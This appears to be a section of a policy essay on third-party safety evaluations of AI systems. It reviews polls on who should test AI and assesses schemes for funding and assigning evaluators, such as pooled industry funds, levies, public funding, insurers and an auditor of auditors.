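A developer that commissions outside evaluations to win approval assumes that people care who does the testing, and American polls suggest that they do. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a nationally representative Gallup survey from spring 2025 on who should test the safety of AI systems before release. Of the respondents, 72% chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose each company. These figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose several answers, and many who chose independent experts may also have wanted the company to test.

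Support looks even higher when a poll asks about a requirement. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults, in which 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share supported "requiring AI companies to publicly disclose the results of safety testing". That wording mentions no cost or delay, and the answers for and against add up to 100%, so respondents seem to have had no way to say they had no opinion. The poll shows that few people object to outside review, but not how much they would give up to get it.

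The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, polled 2,000 American adults on who should make decisions about developing advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked ahead of AI companies, which came fourth. However, someone could trust a scientific body to test a model without wanting it to decide whether companies may build one.

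Survey experiments are more informative than direct questions because they make people choose between combinations of features. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal put safety or innovation first, whether the government or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

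Putting safety first raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points. Putting the government in charge rather than the firms raised it by only about three (roughly 51.5% chose government-run proposals and 48.5% firm-run ones). Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. So people may care more about what the rules are for than about who runs them. But Lundgren and Tallberg didn't offer the option of independent experts, the most popular choice in the Gallup poll.

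### Does outside evaluation raise trust?

People can want AI companies to be independently tested and still distrust a company that has been. The legitimation motive depends on the assumption that an outside evaluation raises trust in an AI company. That assumption is largely untested, because published experiments on it are hard to find.

Opinion trends give little sign that outside evaluations have helped developers win the general public's trust. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,152 American adults, found that trust in AI was low and had barely changed over the past year. In separate research, Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year. But most respondents had probably never heard of evaluators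 such as METR or Apollo Research, and trust might have fallen further without outside testing.

A better-informed audience does seem to notice who paid. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) found that bond investors demanded higher interest when an issuer-paid rating was more favourable than a comparable investor-paid one. These investors had money at stake and a second rating to compare. An AI developer's large business customers might be similarly sceptical of a report the developer had paid for, provided another evaluator had published its own. Ordinary users will seldom see even one report, and a developer that publishes selectively can make sure that the one they see is favourable.

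If this is right, a developer that wants to reassure experts has good reason to give up control over its evaluator, but one that mainly wants to reassure the public may not need to. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by telling 2,000 people about the same developer and the same clean result, and varying whether the company's staff, a paid consultancy, a donor-funded non-profit or a government institute ran the test. With 500 people in each group, they would probably detect differences in trust of about nine percentage points or more. Repeating the survey with an adverse finding would show how much trust a developer loses by disclosing one.

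### Pooled funds

Several proposals would stop developers from paying their own evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. At the spending levels they cite, $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. Six companies would raise between $60 million and $300 million a year. The lower figure is six times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre.

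The fund would choose the evaluators as well as pay them, so developers couldn't pick a lenient one. The proposal includes only one of the four changes tested in Gujarat, payment from a central pool. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, partly because competitors that pool money can face antitrust problems. They would also rotate evaluators who worked with only one company, and give evaluators a protected way to report interference.

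The proposal has some weaknesses. Capital spending is a poor measure for a developer that rents its computing power, so the formula would have to count rent as well. Contributions that grow with spending also give the biggest spender the most influence. If one company spent $100 billion and five others spent $19 billion each, the first would supply just over half the fund, and its departure could seriously damage the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding, which would give an industry body a lot of influence over the early rules.

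A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving. Brundage and colleagues include one among their alternatives, run by either an industry body or an independent one, and think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. It would need a law, and companies that train their models abroad might argue that they shouldn't have to pay. They also mention a pool administered by a regulator and combinations of these methods, but don't recommend any particular one.

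### Assigned evaluators and public money

A third body could choose the evaluator while the developer kept paying, which is how Gujarat now arranges its audits. This would stop evaluators from winning business by being lenient, as the New York garages did. Brundage and colleagues suggest a milder measure, standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor.

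Random assignment works best when many organisations can do the same job. If only two can properly test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, choosing between them at random achieves little, and adding less capable organisations to the lottery would produce bad tests. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where the cost of getting to know a client is high, and *Outsider Oversight* notes that the evidence on forcing companies to rotate auditors is mixed, because long-serving auditors know their clients better. Developers would object to revealing secrets to an organisation they distrusted. Letting them reject one or two evaluators for stated reasons would meet much of that objection.

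Taxpayers could fund evaluations instead, as they already do at the British and American institutes. A publicly funded evaluator depends on continued government support rather than developers' fees, and the American centre has lost directors and had its publications restricted. Government evaluators may not reassure the public much either. In the Gallup poll, fewer people chose the government than independent experts, and a CBS News poll found that majorities across age groups and education levels doubted that US government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. A government could avoid some of these problems by paying for tests that independent organisations design and publish, though taxpayers would still bear a cost that arguably belongs to the companies creating the risk.

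### Insurers and customers as payers

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because both care more about measuring the risk accurately than about pleasing a client. They warn that when companies hire their own auditors, auditing can turn into rubber-stamping, as they believe happened in finance before the 2008 crisis.

Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible evaluations. But they acknowledge that AI accidents could be global and affect many policyholders at once, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. They argue that clear liability laws would have to come first. Without them, a developer that doesn't expect to pay for the harm has little reason to buy insurance, even at a low premium.

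Customers could also pay for evaluations, but each gains only a little from one that benefits them all. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and is worth $1,000 to each of 1,000 business customers. Together they would gain $1 million, but none would pay for it alone. A very large buyer has more to gain, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, especially for health and defence. Customers can also stop wanting bad news. Like the investors in the student experiment, a bank that has built its services on one developer's model may prefer a report that says the model is safe.

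### Checking the evaluators

Developers could also keep paying for evaluations if someone else checked the results. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies. It could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. If it repeated a fifth of all evaluations, as the colleges did in Gujarat, and each repeat cost as much as the original, the total cost of testing would rise by 20%. The team repeating an evaluation would also need access to the model, so more outsiders would see the developer's secrets.

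None of the payment schemes would guarantee that access, but the European Commission can already demand it under the AI Act. If the Commission chose qualified outside experts at random, paid them a fixed fee and had a second team repeat some of their work, its system would be similar to the one that worked in Gujarat.
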